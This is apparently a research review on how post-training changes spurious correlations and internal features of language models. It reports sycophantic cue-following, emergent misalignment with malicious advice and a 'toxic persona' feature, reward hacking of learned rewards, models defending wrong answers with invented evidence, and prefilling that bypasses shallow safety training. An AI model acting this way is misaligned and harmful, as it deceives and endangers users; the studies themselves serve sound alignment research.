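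To reverse the training, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before the training, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same. This is better evidence than the similarity of the parameters, since small changes to many parameters can have large effects, as they did here. The result shows that the toxic neurons still worked when strongly activated, but not which prompts would activate them that strongly, because a prompt can't change a neuron's key.

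On the tested prompts, these neurons did contribute less to the output after DPO, but the model kept the capacity to produce toxic words. Toxicity is also not a spurious correlation, and a model may need to represent insults to recognise them.

Jain and colleagues found that most of the correction came from a few neurons, whereas Lee and colleagues found it spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggested that the penalty for drifting from the starting model may favour many small changes, but did not test this.

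### A circuit that follows misleading cues

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin followed a spurious feature through the stages of training after pretraining. The feature is a cue, text that points to one option in a multiple-choice question without giving real evidence for it. They used four main kinds: a user's opinion ("I think the answer is B"), an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example showing the same question with a wrong answer. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

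They first used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible for these errors, replacing one head's output at a time with its output from the same question without the cue. They then replaced the outputs of the eight most effective heads together on other questions where the cue had caused an error. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the errors, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test errors had also been used to select the heads. In the two models where they tried it, replacing heads chosen without using one kind of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors caused by that kind. In a larger Qwen model, the effect was spread across more heads.

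Changing the heads changed the answers, which is direct evidence that the model relies on them. The evidence that the mechanism dates from pretraining is less direct. Gupta and colleagues copied two sets of the main heads' weights from a pretrained model into its fine-tuned version. These weights help determine which tokens each head attends to and what information it passes on. The fine-tuned model caved on 81% to 82% of a fixed set of questions after the copying, compared with 80% before it. So the difference between the two models was not in those weights, although it could be in the layers that supply the heads with information. Gupta and colleagues also reset whole attention layers to their state without the cue. The most effective layer accounted for 51% of the caving before fine-tuning and 54% after, and it was the same layer in three of five models.

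Pretrained models can appear not to cave in chat format, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's, because most of them fail to answer even uncued questions in that format. In plain text they caved often. When Gupta and colleagues gave the pretrained and fine-tuned versions the same plain-text questions, fine-tuning significantly reduced caving in four of six models. It increased caving from 33% to 43% in OLMo-2, though the increase was not significant when they scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters. So post-training often weakened the effect of cues somewhat in plain text, even if the heads remained.

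Gupta and colleagues brought the behaviour into chat format by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama model on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On questions chosen because an already fine-tuned model caved on them, the new models picked the cued option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Replacing the eight heads corrected 54% to 73% of the new models' errors. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect on caving.

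Some of this may reflect weaker ability, since the models trained on 200 examples answered only 48% to 54% of the uncued questions correctly, compared with 73% for the model trained on 939,000. But without any training, placing eight unrelated turns of dialogue before the question raised caving from 22% to 69%. In a separate test, the same text without the chat roles did not increase the effect of cues. The chat format seems to help activate a mechanism that the pretrained model already has. These experiments show that a few examples can activate the mechanism, but not how many it would take to stop the model from using it.

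The final stage of training, RLVR, made the cues more influential. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after this stage on up to four sets of questions each. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple testing. Some increases were modest, such as about 5 percentage points on the main questions for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, where RLVR had changed the parameters 45 times less.

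To find out what had changed, the researchers took two models and replaced the attention patterns in six middle layers of each with those of its counterpart from before or after RLVR. When the cue was a user's opinion, this moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the counterpart's level. In Tulu, some random sets of layers at first moved it as much, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included a layer with one of the main cue-following heads. New random sets without the relevant layers moved the effect by less than 30%.

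Since RLVR uses no human judgements, the increase is weak evidence about training on human preferences. The circuit also matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. In free-form answers, replacing the heads reversed about 16% of errors in one Gemma model and 7% in Llama, which was barely better than chance.

The training recipe also mattered. Meta's chat model, built from the same pretrained Llama as Tulu-3, was 15 to 16 percentage points less susceptible to cues than the final Tulu model. The 200 examples contained no counterexamples to cues, so the experiment did not test whether targeted data would help, as it did for Matton and colleagues.

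Deleting the mechanism would also make the model less accurate when the cue is correct. When Gupta and colleagues cut a Gemma model's attention to the cue to a tenth of its original level, they removed 75% of the increase in caving caused by wrong cues, but also 76% of the gain in accuracy from correct cues.

### Partisan features in Llama 3.1

After fine-tuning, one model's output seems to depend less on political leaning, although the model still encodes it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta produced with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The pretrained model continued the opening "Medicare for All would" with a claim that the policy would be a disaster, while the Instruct model continued it with a neutral description.

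A probe from earlier work could tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by the Instruct model's activations on their tweets, with an AUC of 0.935, so the fine-tuned model still encoded party. Tam ran 84 short prompts through the pretrained and Instruct models and measured the activations along the probe's direction. The scores varied less in the Instruct model, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.235 in the pretrained model. But Tam acknowledges that the pretrained model's scores may not measure partisanship, because the probe was fitted to the Instruct model.

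Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Five of these features corresponded to recognisable political themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden. In the Instruct model, none of the five was active on any of the 84 prompts. But even in the pretrained model they were active only occasionally, and one was active on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car as well as on political ones.

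The most informative test added a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text. With the anti-Biden direction added, the pretrained model described government diversity programmes as "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a neutral description. Tam concludes that fine-tuning stopped the partisan features from influencing the text but left the features themselves intact. Tam also notes that the partisan score moved equally in both models. But adding αd to an activation h changes its score h·w by α(d·w) in any model, so the equal movement is not evidence of what fine-tuning preserved.

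If the path was cut, preference training did reduce the model's reliance on party, even though a probe can still detect party. However, earlier work reversed the Instruct model's political stances by amplifying the whole partisan direction, so fine-tuning may have only weakened the path, or cut it only for some features. The test of individual features covered 12 prompts in one model. Also, political leaning, like toxicity, is not in itself a spurious correlation.

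### Why training may act mainly on the first few tokens

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why preference training might leave much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Earlier measurements had shown that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. This makes the training easy to bypass, because someone who can supply the first words of a harmful answer may get the model to complete it.

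Young considers a model trained to minimise the expected harm of its answers plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let hₜ be the expected harm once the first t tokens are fixed, averaged over the ways in which the model might continue. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is the average, over the possible earlier tokens, of:

Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens) )

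The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position t. If all of them lead to the same expected harm, hₜ does not vary and the covariance is zero.

Suppose a model begins half of its answers to a dangerous request with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", and that every "Sure" answer is harmful (a score of 1) and every "Sorry" answer is harmless (a score of 0). Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and stays fixed at 1 or 0 after it, so all of the training signal falls on that token. Training makes "Sorry" more likely, but it doesn't teach the model to switch to a harmless answer after "Sure".

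Young defines the harm horizon as the position by which the harm is settled, and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. If harm becomes clear gradually, each position's contribution is limited by how much its token reduces uncertainty about harm.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the concentration on early tokens by the model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has started one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all give weaker training signals to later tokens, partly because early tokens influence every prediction that follows.

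Young's theorem is about the model's outputs and doesn't directly imply anything about its representations. The training signal from the first token passes back through all the layers, so it could change the internal features a lot. All positions share parameters, so training on the first token can also change the outputs at later positions. Young shows that these side effects are uncorrelated with harm, given that the harm is already settled.

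The theorem's main assumption also fits refusals better than it fits many spurious correlations. A one-word answer such as "France" may be complete after the first token, but when a model writes too much because annotators preferred long answers, the length depends on choices made throughout the text.

As a remedy, Young proposes training the model on answers that have already started badly and penalising it for not recovering. This provides a training signal at later positions in the answer and, like adding counterexamples, covers cases that ordinary training leaves out.

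### Overt and covert prejudice about dialect

Some of the best-known evidence for the pessimistic view concerns African American English (AAE). When a model is used to judge people by their writing, dialect is a spurious feature because web text links AAE to racial stereotypes, but speaking it does not indicate whether someone is intelligent or lazy.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured which adjectives language models associated with the writers of texts in African American English or Standard American English. Many of the texts came in pairs that had the same meaning and differed only in dialect. The paper calls a stereotype covert if the dialect alone brought it out, and overt if it appeared when the prompt named a racial group.

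To study the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with RLHF. They rated how favourable each model's main associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| Type of stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in overt stereotypes was statistically significant, but the small change in covert ones was not. But each average came from nine prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement in covert stereotypes. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

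In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment by doing the preference training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, using DPO and two other methods. The pattern of covert associations stayed much the same under all three, and it persisted with a different base model, other preference datasets and longer training. Overt associations changed more, but the measurements were noisy because few words name racial groups directly. The pattern before preference training also differed from the one Hofmann and colleagues had found, since Llama 3 linked AAE with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits.

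One explanation is that the feedback contained no relevant counterexamples. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets lack examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Raters recognise overt racism and mark it down, but they may never see two judgements that differ only because of the writer's dialect. Barnhart and colleagues translated their preference data into African American English (AAE), with little effect on the overall pattern. Translation doesn't supply the missing comparison, because each judgement is still about which reply is more helpful or less harmful. Some feedback may even reinforce the prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to texts closer to AAE.

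Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested data aimed directly at the problem. They first confirmed that three more recent models, all with post-training, still rated tweets in AAE less favourably than Standard American English versions with the same meaning. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that the bias was larger when the prompt was explicit, possibly because their prompts named the dialect instead of a racial group. This result suggests that post-training has not reliably removed even prejudice that is easy to notice.

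They then fine-tuned a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, using its own score for the Standard American English version as the target. This provided the kind of counterexamples the preference data lacked, though with labels from the model instead of people. The gap narrowed for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, as it had in training, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared the two versions side by side. The correction may have been tied to the training format, or it may have been too weak for the harder side-by-side comparison. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

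## The view that fine-tuning can change the internal features

In some experiments, training a model on one narrow subject has changed its answers to many unrelated questions. This would be unlikely if fine-tuning only added corrections tied to its own examples. Researchers who think fine-tuning can change internal features explain this as a change in the activity of features that affect many kinds of behaviour. If a spurious correlation depended on such a feature, a modest number of examples might correct it even in situations they did not cover.

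The most detailed evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible.

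### From bad advice to malice

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI began by showing that the effect also occurred outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. To measure misalignment, they gave each model 44 prompts and had another model count the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

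Reinforcement learning had the same effect. An automatic grader rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for giving wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that the training drew on a representation the model already had. Some of the resulting models referred in their written reasoning to playing a "bad boy persona".

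### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network with which Tam found partisan features. It approximates each activation a as a sum of directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and the number f in front of it measures how active it is. Training makes the sum as close to a as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Because so few features are active at once, people can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

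Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's pretraining data. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code:

1. They ran both versions on the 44 prompts and calculated each feature's average activity.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
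3. They steered the original model with each of these in turn, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, tenth in the ranking and named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. This is direct evidence that the feature affects the output. The change in the feature's activity also separated the misaligned models from the others without error.

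No single feature accounted for all the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and steering with one of these caused factual errors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. When the model becomes more like a malicious character, bad advice becomes more probable, which lowers the error on a training set of bad advice, but the same character also does other bad things. The link between bad advice and malice resembles a spurious correlation, because villains in pretraining text may often give bad advice, but most people who give bad advice are not villains.

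The model's internal features could also change before its outputs did. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features at the other end of the ranking, which become less active. Several of them related to answering questions or giving advice. Many of the features that worked best for restoring good behaviour could do little to make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad data therefore seems to weaken helpful features as well as strengthen harmful ones.

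### Repairing the model with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. They report this as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Elsewhere in the paper they say 200 or "a few hundred" are needed.

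In another run, 35 steps of training on correct health advice instead of code reduced misalignment to 0.5%. This is stronger evidence that fine-tuning can change the internal features, because health advice contains no counterexamples to insecure code. A correction that applied only to inputs like the training data would not have affected the model's answers about politics or money.

The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original subject reverses the first round of training more fully, while data from other subjects mainly stops its effects from spreading beyond the original subject. On a wider range of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps.

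The repair used supervised fine-tuning on correct examples, with no human preferences, and these results measure only the model's outputs. The steering tests make it plausible that the repair worked by reducing the activation of the toxic persona feature, but a low misalignment score does not show that it did.

### The same features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of harmful medical, legal or security advice written by another model. They compared these models with versions fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. The harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the good advice produced almost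 no misalignment.

Only 7% to 27% of the features changed in average activity, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. These percentages are less informative than they look because many features were probably never active on the 44 test prompts, and so could not have shown a change. The autoencoders have at least 131,000 features, of which about 50 to 100 are active on any one token.

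The change was concentrated in a few features, which is better evidence that fine-tuning was selective, but the features that changed most were not necessarily the ones that mattered. Most of the 200 that changed most had to do with things like conversation structure. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of what activated them, favouring themes such as deception, mockery and refusal. Steering with 20% of these candidates produced misalignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict its effect.

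One of the most effective features, which responded to requests for an "evil" assistant, gave the largest model a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Subtracting a similar feature from another misaligned model reduced its rate to about 1%. Features drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

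### Rewriting and reweighting

These experiments show that fine-tuning can change which features are active, but not that it changes the features themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, a different group, make this distinction precise. They approximate the log-odds that a model shows some behaviour as:

log-odds = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + constant

Here each z measures how far the model's activation lies along one of a few directions associated with the behaviour. Fine-tuning rewrites the features if it changes these directions, and reweights them if it changes only the typical values of z, the weights or the constant. In the bird example, setting the weight on the background to zero is reweighting. Rewriting would change what the network's bird and background features respond to.

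By this definition, the persona experiments look like reweighting, since a feature from pretraining became more active after one round of fine-tuning and probably less active after the next. But the method could hardly have found anything other than reweighting, because it used an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning. The advantage, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes, is that any change in the autoencoder's output must come from the model, because the autoencoder has not changed. The disadvantage is that its directions are also fixed, so it can describe a new feature only as a mixture of old ones.

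A crosscoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If fine-tuning leaves a feature alone, its two directions have similar lengths. Researchers can therefore score each feature by:

score = length in tuned model / (length in original + length in tuned model)

A score near 0 means that only the original model has the feature, near 0.5 that both models have it, and near 1 that only the fine-tuned model has it.

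### SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it generates during training. Both methods started from the same pretrained models and used the same 47,000 maths problems. In SFT, the models imitated solutions written by a larger model, while in reinforcement learning an automatic check compared their final answers with the correct ones.

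Most features scored close to 0.5 under both methods. But under SFT, many features scored above 0.8 and a noticeable number scored near 0, so SFT seems to have created some features and abandoned others. Few features scored in either range under reinforcement learning. The most distinctive SFT features appeared early and mostly stayed, while the most distinctive reinforcement learning features kept changing until late in training.

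This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can rewrite features, though the changes were not always improvements. One model's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 78% to 30% after SFT on maths, but was still 76% after reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that helped the models trained with reinforcement learning on subjects other than maths. They took questions that a model got right only after this training and found 50 features in one model, and 16 in the other, that had become more active on all five tests. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Raising them in the original models corrected 13% to 56%. The original models had got all these questions wrong, so even random changes to their answers would have corrected some, and the smaller gains mean little. The larger ones suggest that the pretrained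 model already had abilities that it was not using, which fits the hopeful view.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, which by itself could cause larger internal changes, as it did in the counting experiments of Jain and colleagues. SFT also trained the models to imitate another model's writing style, which reinforcement learning did not require.

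*Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports a similar contrast between SFT and DPO in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the model towards and away from two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition. They then measured the overlap between each behaviour's directions before and after training, on a scale from 0 (entirely different directions) to 1 (the same set). The overlap averaged 0.745 for SFT and 0.939 for DPO. Running DPO after SFT did not restore the original directions.

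Here again the learning rate for SFT was higher, this time by a factor of 20, and SFT ran for more steps. DPO also seems to have changed the model's behaviour much less. The results for sycophancy include one of the paper's two behaviour scores:

| Training | Overlap with original directions | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT towards sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.886 |
| SFT away from sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.442 |
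| DPO towards sycophancy | 0.938 | 0.370 |
| DPO away from sycophancy | 0.939 | 0.342 |

The two SFT models behaved very differently from each other, while the two DPO models behaved almost alike even though their training had opposite aims. The other score shows the same pattern. DPO may have preserved the directions largely because it had little effect on behaviour. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO after each had changed behaviour by the same amount.

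Even SFT did not completely replace the old directions, which still separated examples of the behaviour from other examples 81% to 97% as well as the new directions did. The evidence that DPO works by reweighting is indirect. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* shows that the directions stayed nearly the same after DPO, but its measurements of how the model used them varied with the behaviour and the estimation method.

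DPO and online reinforcement learning may also differ from each other. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, studied four pairs of public models, each pair being a model before and after this last stage of training. They treated each model as a network of connections between its layers. They estimated a connection's importance by multiplying the signal it carries by the sensitivity of the model's error to that signal, which approximates the effect of cutting the connection.

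In the three pairs that used online reinforcement learning, the connections generally became stronger and their pattern more varied. On one maths benchmark, for the longest stretches of text analysed, average strength rose by 7% to 24%. In the one pair that used DPO, it fell by 4%, and the changes were inconsistent overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. A model that keeps generating new answers has to handle a wider range of its own reasoning, whereas DPO learns from a set of pairs that changes rarely or not at all. But there was only one DPO pair, and it was built on a different model from the others, so the difference could have many other causes.

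These findings are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, because a model can use the same features more strongly and in more combinations. They also fit the earlier result that DPO left a model's toxic neurons almost unchanged.

None of the three comparisons collected human preferences. The reinforcement learning was mostly on maths and used automatic scoring. For DPO, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* used 3,480 pairs about sycophancy from an existing dataset and pairs about repetition built with another language model. The results suggest how each training method tends to change a model internally, but human judgements are noisier than checks on maths answers and might produce different changes.

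### Undoing recent and older learning

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still hold that fine-tuning leaves pretrained mechanisms in place. Steering with the toxic persona feature worked on the original GPT-4o, which was not misaligned and had already been through OpenAI's post-training, so the feature was still present after that training and could control the output. Gupta and colleagues explain cue-following similarly, arguing that later training changes when and how strongly a model uses heads it already has.

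Fine-tuning did not erase the toxic persona feature, but it only has to stop the feature from affecting answers where it should not to reduce the model's reliance on it. Fine-tuning on health advice repaired a model trained on insecure code, which suggests that a change in reliance can extend well beyond the training examples. This result does not rule out prompts that would activate the feature again.

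A stronger objection is that the repair undid something the model had only just learned. GPT-4o had behaved well before the 6,000 examples that misaligned it, and its parameters were probably still close to those of the well-behaved version. A little fine-tuning could then be enough to restore behavior that much more training had established. By contrast, there may be no earlier version of the model that lacked a spurious correlation from pretraining, and many more examples will have reinforced it. Wang and colleagues caution that they have shown only that this kind of misalignment is easy to repair.

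One of their other experiments supports this caution. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. It gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts, including unprompted recommendations of suicide, probably as a side effect of that training. Fine-tuning it on correct synthetic advice reduced this rate or left it about the same. Fine-tuning it on harmless answers and code written by people increased the rate, in some cases tripling it. This misbehaviour also came from later training, not pretraining, but it was already established before the experiment, and a small amount of harmless data did not reliably remove it.

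## The view that preference data brings spurious correlations of its own

Human feedback can also give a model spurious correlations that it did not have before, even if every judgement is right. Suppose people always pick the better of two answers, and the better answer is usually longer. Training on their choices can then reward length along with quality. Researchers who hold this view argue that using preference data to repair a pretrained model may introduce new spurious correlations, and that more of the same data will not help.

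### How correct labels can reward length

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Let θ be the list of weights and Δφ the list of differences between the winner's features and the loser's. The winner then outscores the loser by the margin m = θ·Δφ, and the loss for the pair is:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

This is the same as −log σ(m), the usual loss for reward models. DPO also uses it, with a margin computed from the probabilities of the two answers. One step of gradient descent on a pair, with learning rate η, changes the weights by:

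change in θ = η σ(−m) Δφ

Here σ(−m) is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. If all the weights start at zero, σ(−m) is ½ for every pair, so the first step over the whole dataset is η/2 times the mean of Δφ. Any feature that is more common in winners gains weight, whether or not it is the reason they won.

In this example, quality is the intended feature and length is the spurious one. In every pair, people correctly choose the answer that is better by one unit. The chosen answer is one unit longer in 75% of the pairs and one unit shorter in 25%, so the mean differences are 1 for quality and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for length. With η = 1, the first step gives quality a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0.25.

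The model now ranks every training pair correctly. Even when the better answer is shorter, it scores higher by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But if someone pads a worse answer until it is three units longer than the better one, the worse answer scores higher by 3 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. Testing the model on new pairs from the same source would not reveal this error, because the answers in those pairs never differ so much in length.

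Further training partly corrects the error. Pairs with a shorter winner have smaller margins, so σ(−m) is larger for them and each one changes the weights more. There are a third as many of these pairs, so the weight on length stops changing when each has three times the effect of a pair with a longer winner. If training went on forever, the weight on length would settle at ½ log 3, or about 0.55, while the weight on quality would keep growing. Length would therefore matter less and less compared with quality, but real training stops well before that point.

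*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) similarly derives that, in recommender systems, DPO raises the weight of any feature more strongly associated with winners than with losers.

### Learned rewards in robotics

Researchers saw this kind of failure in simulated robots before they had a theory of it for language models. Tien, He and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a later version of their study of causal confusion, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot movements. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so there were no human errors in them. Other robots then learned by reinforcement learning to maximise either the learned reward or the true one:

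| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the reward model learned to favour a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a low absolute distance. The two agree in the training data because the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. As a result, the robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

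The learned rewards scored this bad behaviour higher than the behaviour of robots trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicted how well the robot would do. Maximising a reward can lead a robot into situations that the comparisons never covered. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the results. The reward models were small and not pretrained, so the experiment does not show whether a pretrained model would make the same mistakes.

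### More data of the same kind

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, asked whether unlimited preference data would remove the weight on spurious features. They studied DPO in a model where the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Let θ now stand for the changes in the weights since the start of training. With infinite data, training settles where:

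Σθ = (2/β) μ

Here μ is the mean of Δφ, and Σ is a table of the average product of every two feature differences. From this equation they prove that spurious features generically end up with non-zero weight under either of two conditions. One is that winners and losers differ in a spurious feature on average. The other is that differences in a spurious feature correlate with differences in an intended one. The proof assumes that:

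- the features are fixed, and training changes only the weights on them
- people's choices would stay the same if only the spurious features changed
- margins stay small, so that σ(−m) is close to ½ − m/4
- no feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others.

The correlation with length can matter even if winners aren't longer than losers on average. Suppose winners are longer when they are much better and shorter when they are only slightly better. The model's predictions are least certain for the close pairs, where the winner is shorter, so rewarding brevity can lower the loss.

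A further theorem divides the model's error under new conditions into two parts. The estimation error comes from having a limited sample and shrinks towards zero as the data grows. The shift error comes from features whose correlations have changed since training, and more data of the old kind does not change it. The theorem also assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that the new conditions are not too different from the old ones.

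The word "generically" allows for exceptions in which the effects on the spurious weight cancel exactly. One important exception arises when the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)), as is usually assumed, r is a weighted sum of intended features alone, and the model has access to those features. With unlimited data, the weights that minimise the loss are then the true ones, which are zero for every spurious feature. The first step still raises the spurious weight, but later steps should bring it back down.

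Moya and colleagues ran a simulation in which the labels followed this rule. The spurious weight rose above the value they had predicted, then drifted down, but was still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for their approximation.

A spurious feature therefore keeps its weight only if conditions depart from this ideal, but they often do. People may choose more consistently than the formula predicts, as in the example of quality and length. Training may stop early, or a limit on the size of the weights may favor spreading weight over several correlated features. The model may also be unable to measure the intended feature accurately.

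That last condition held in their experiment with a neural network. They generated intended and spurious features artificially, used a second, random network to mix them, and trained a small network on preferences between the mixed outputs. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, accuracy was about 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

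However, the strongest spurious feature tracked quality with much less noise than the intended features did. Relying on it was the best way to predict the training labels, so more of the same data was unlikely to help. This resembles the ice cream example, where the model has no direct record of the weather.

### Length and agreement in human preferences

The theory matters in practice only if real preference data contains such correlations, and it does contain one with length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and that this effect was consistent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the data.

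The example of quality and length suggests why. After the first step, two extra units of length raise the reward model's score as much as one extra unit of quality. Because adding words is easier than improving quality, a language model that maximises this reward will tend to write longer answers.

People sometimes prefer the shorter of two answers, so preference data contains natural counterexamples to the correlation between length and preference. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from a public collection of about 140,000 human comparisons of chatbots. It selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that gives too much weight to length should do badly on these pairs.

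It is harder to say how much of the preference for length is spurious, because a complete answer often has to be longer than an incomplete one. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites an experiment in which balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers weakened the reward model's preference for length but lowered its overall accuracy. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled. Some recent reward models may have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that, on school maths questions, an older reward model rewarded wordiness while state-of-the-art ones could penalise it.

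Human judges also reward agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Human approval of the answers rose, but their accuracy barely improved.

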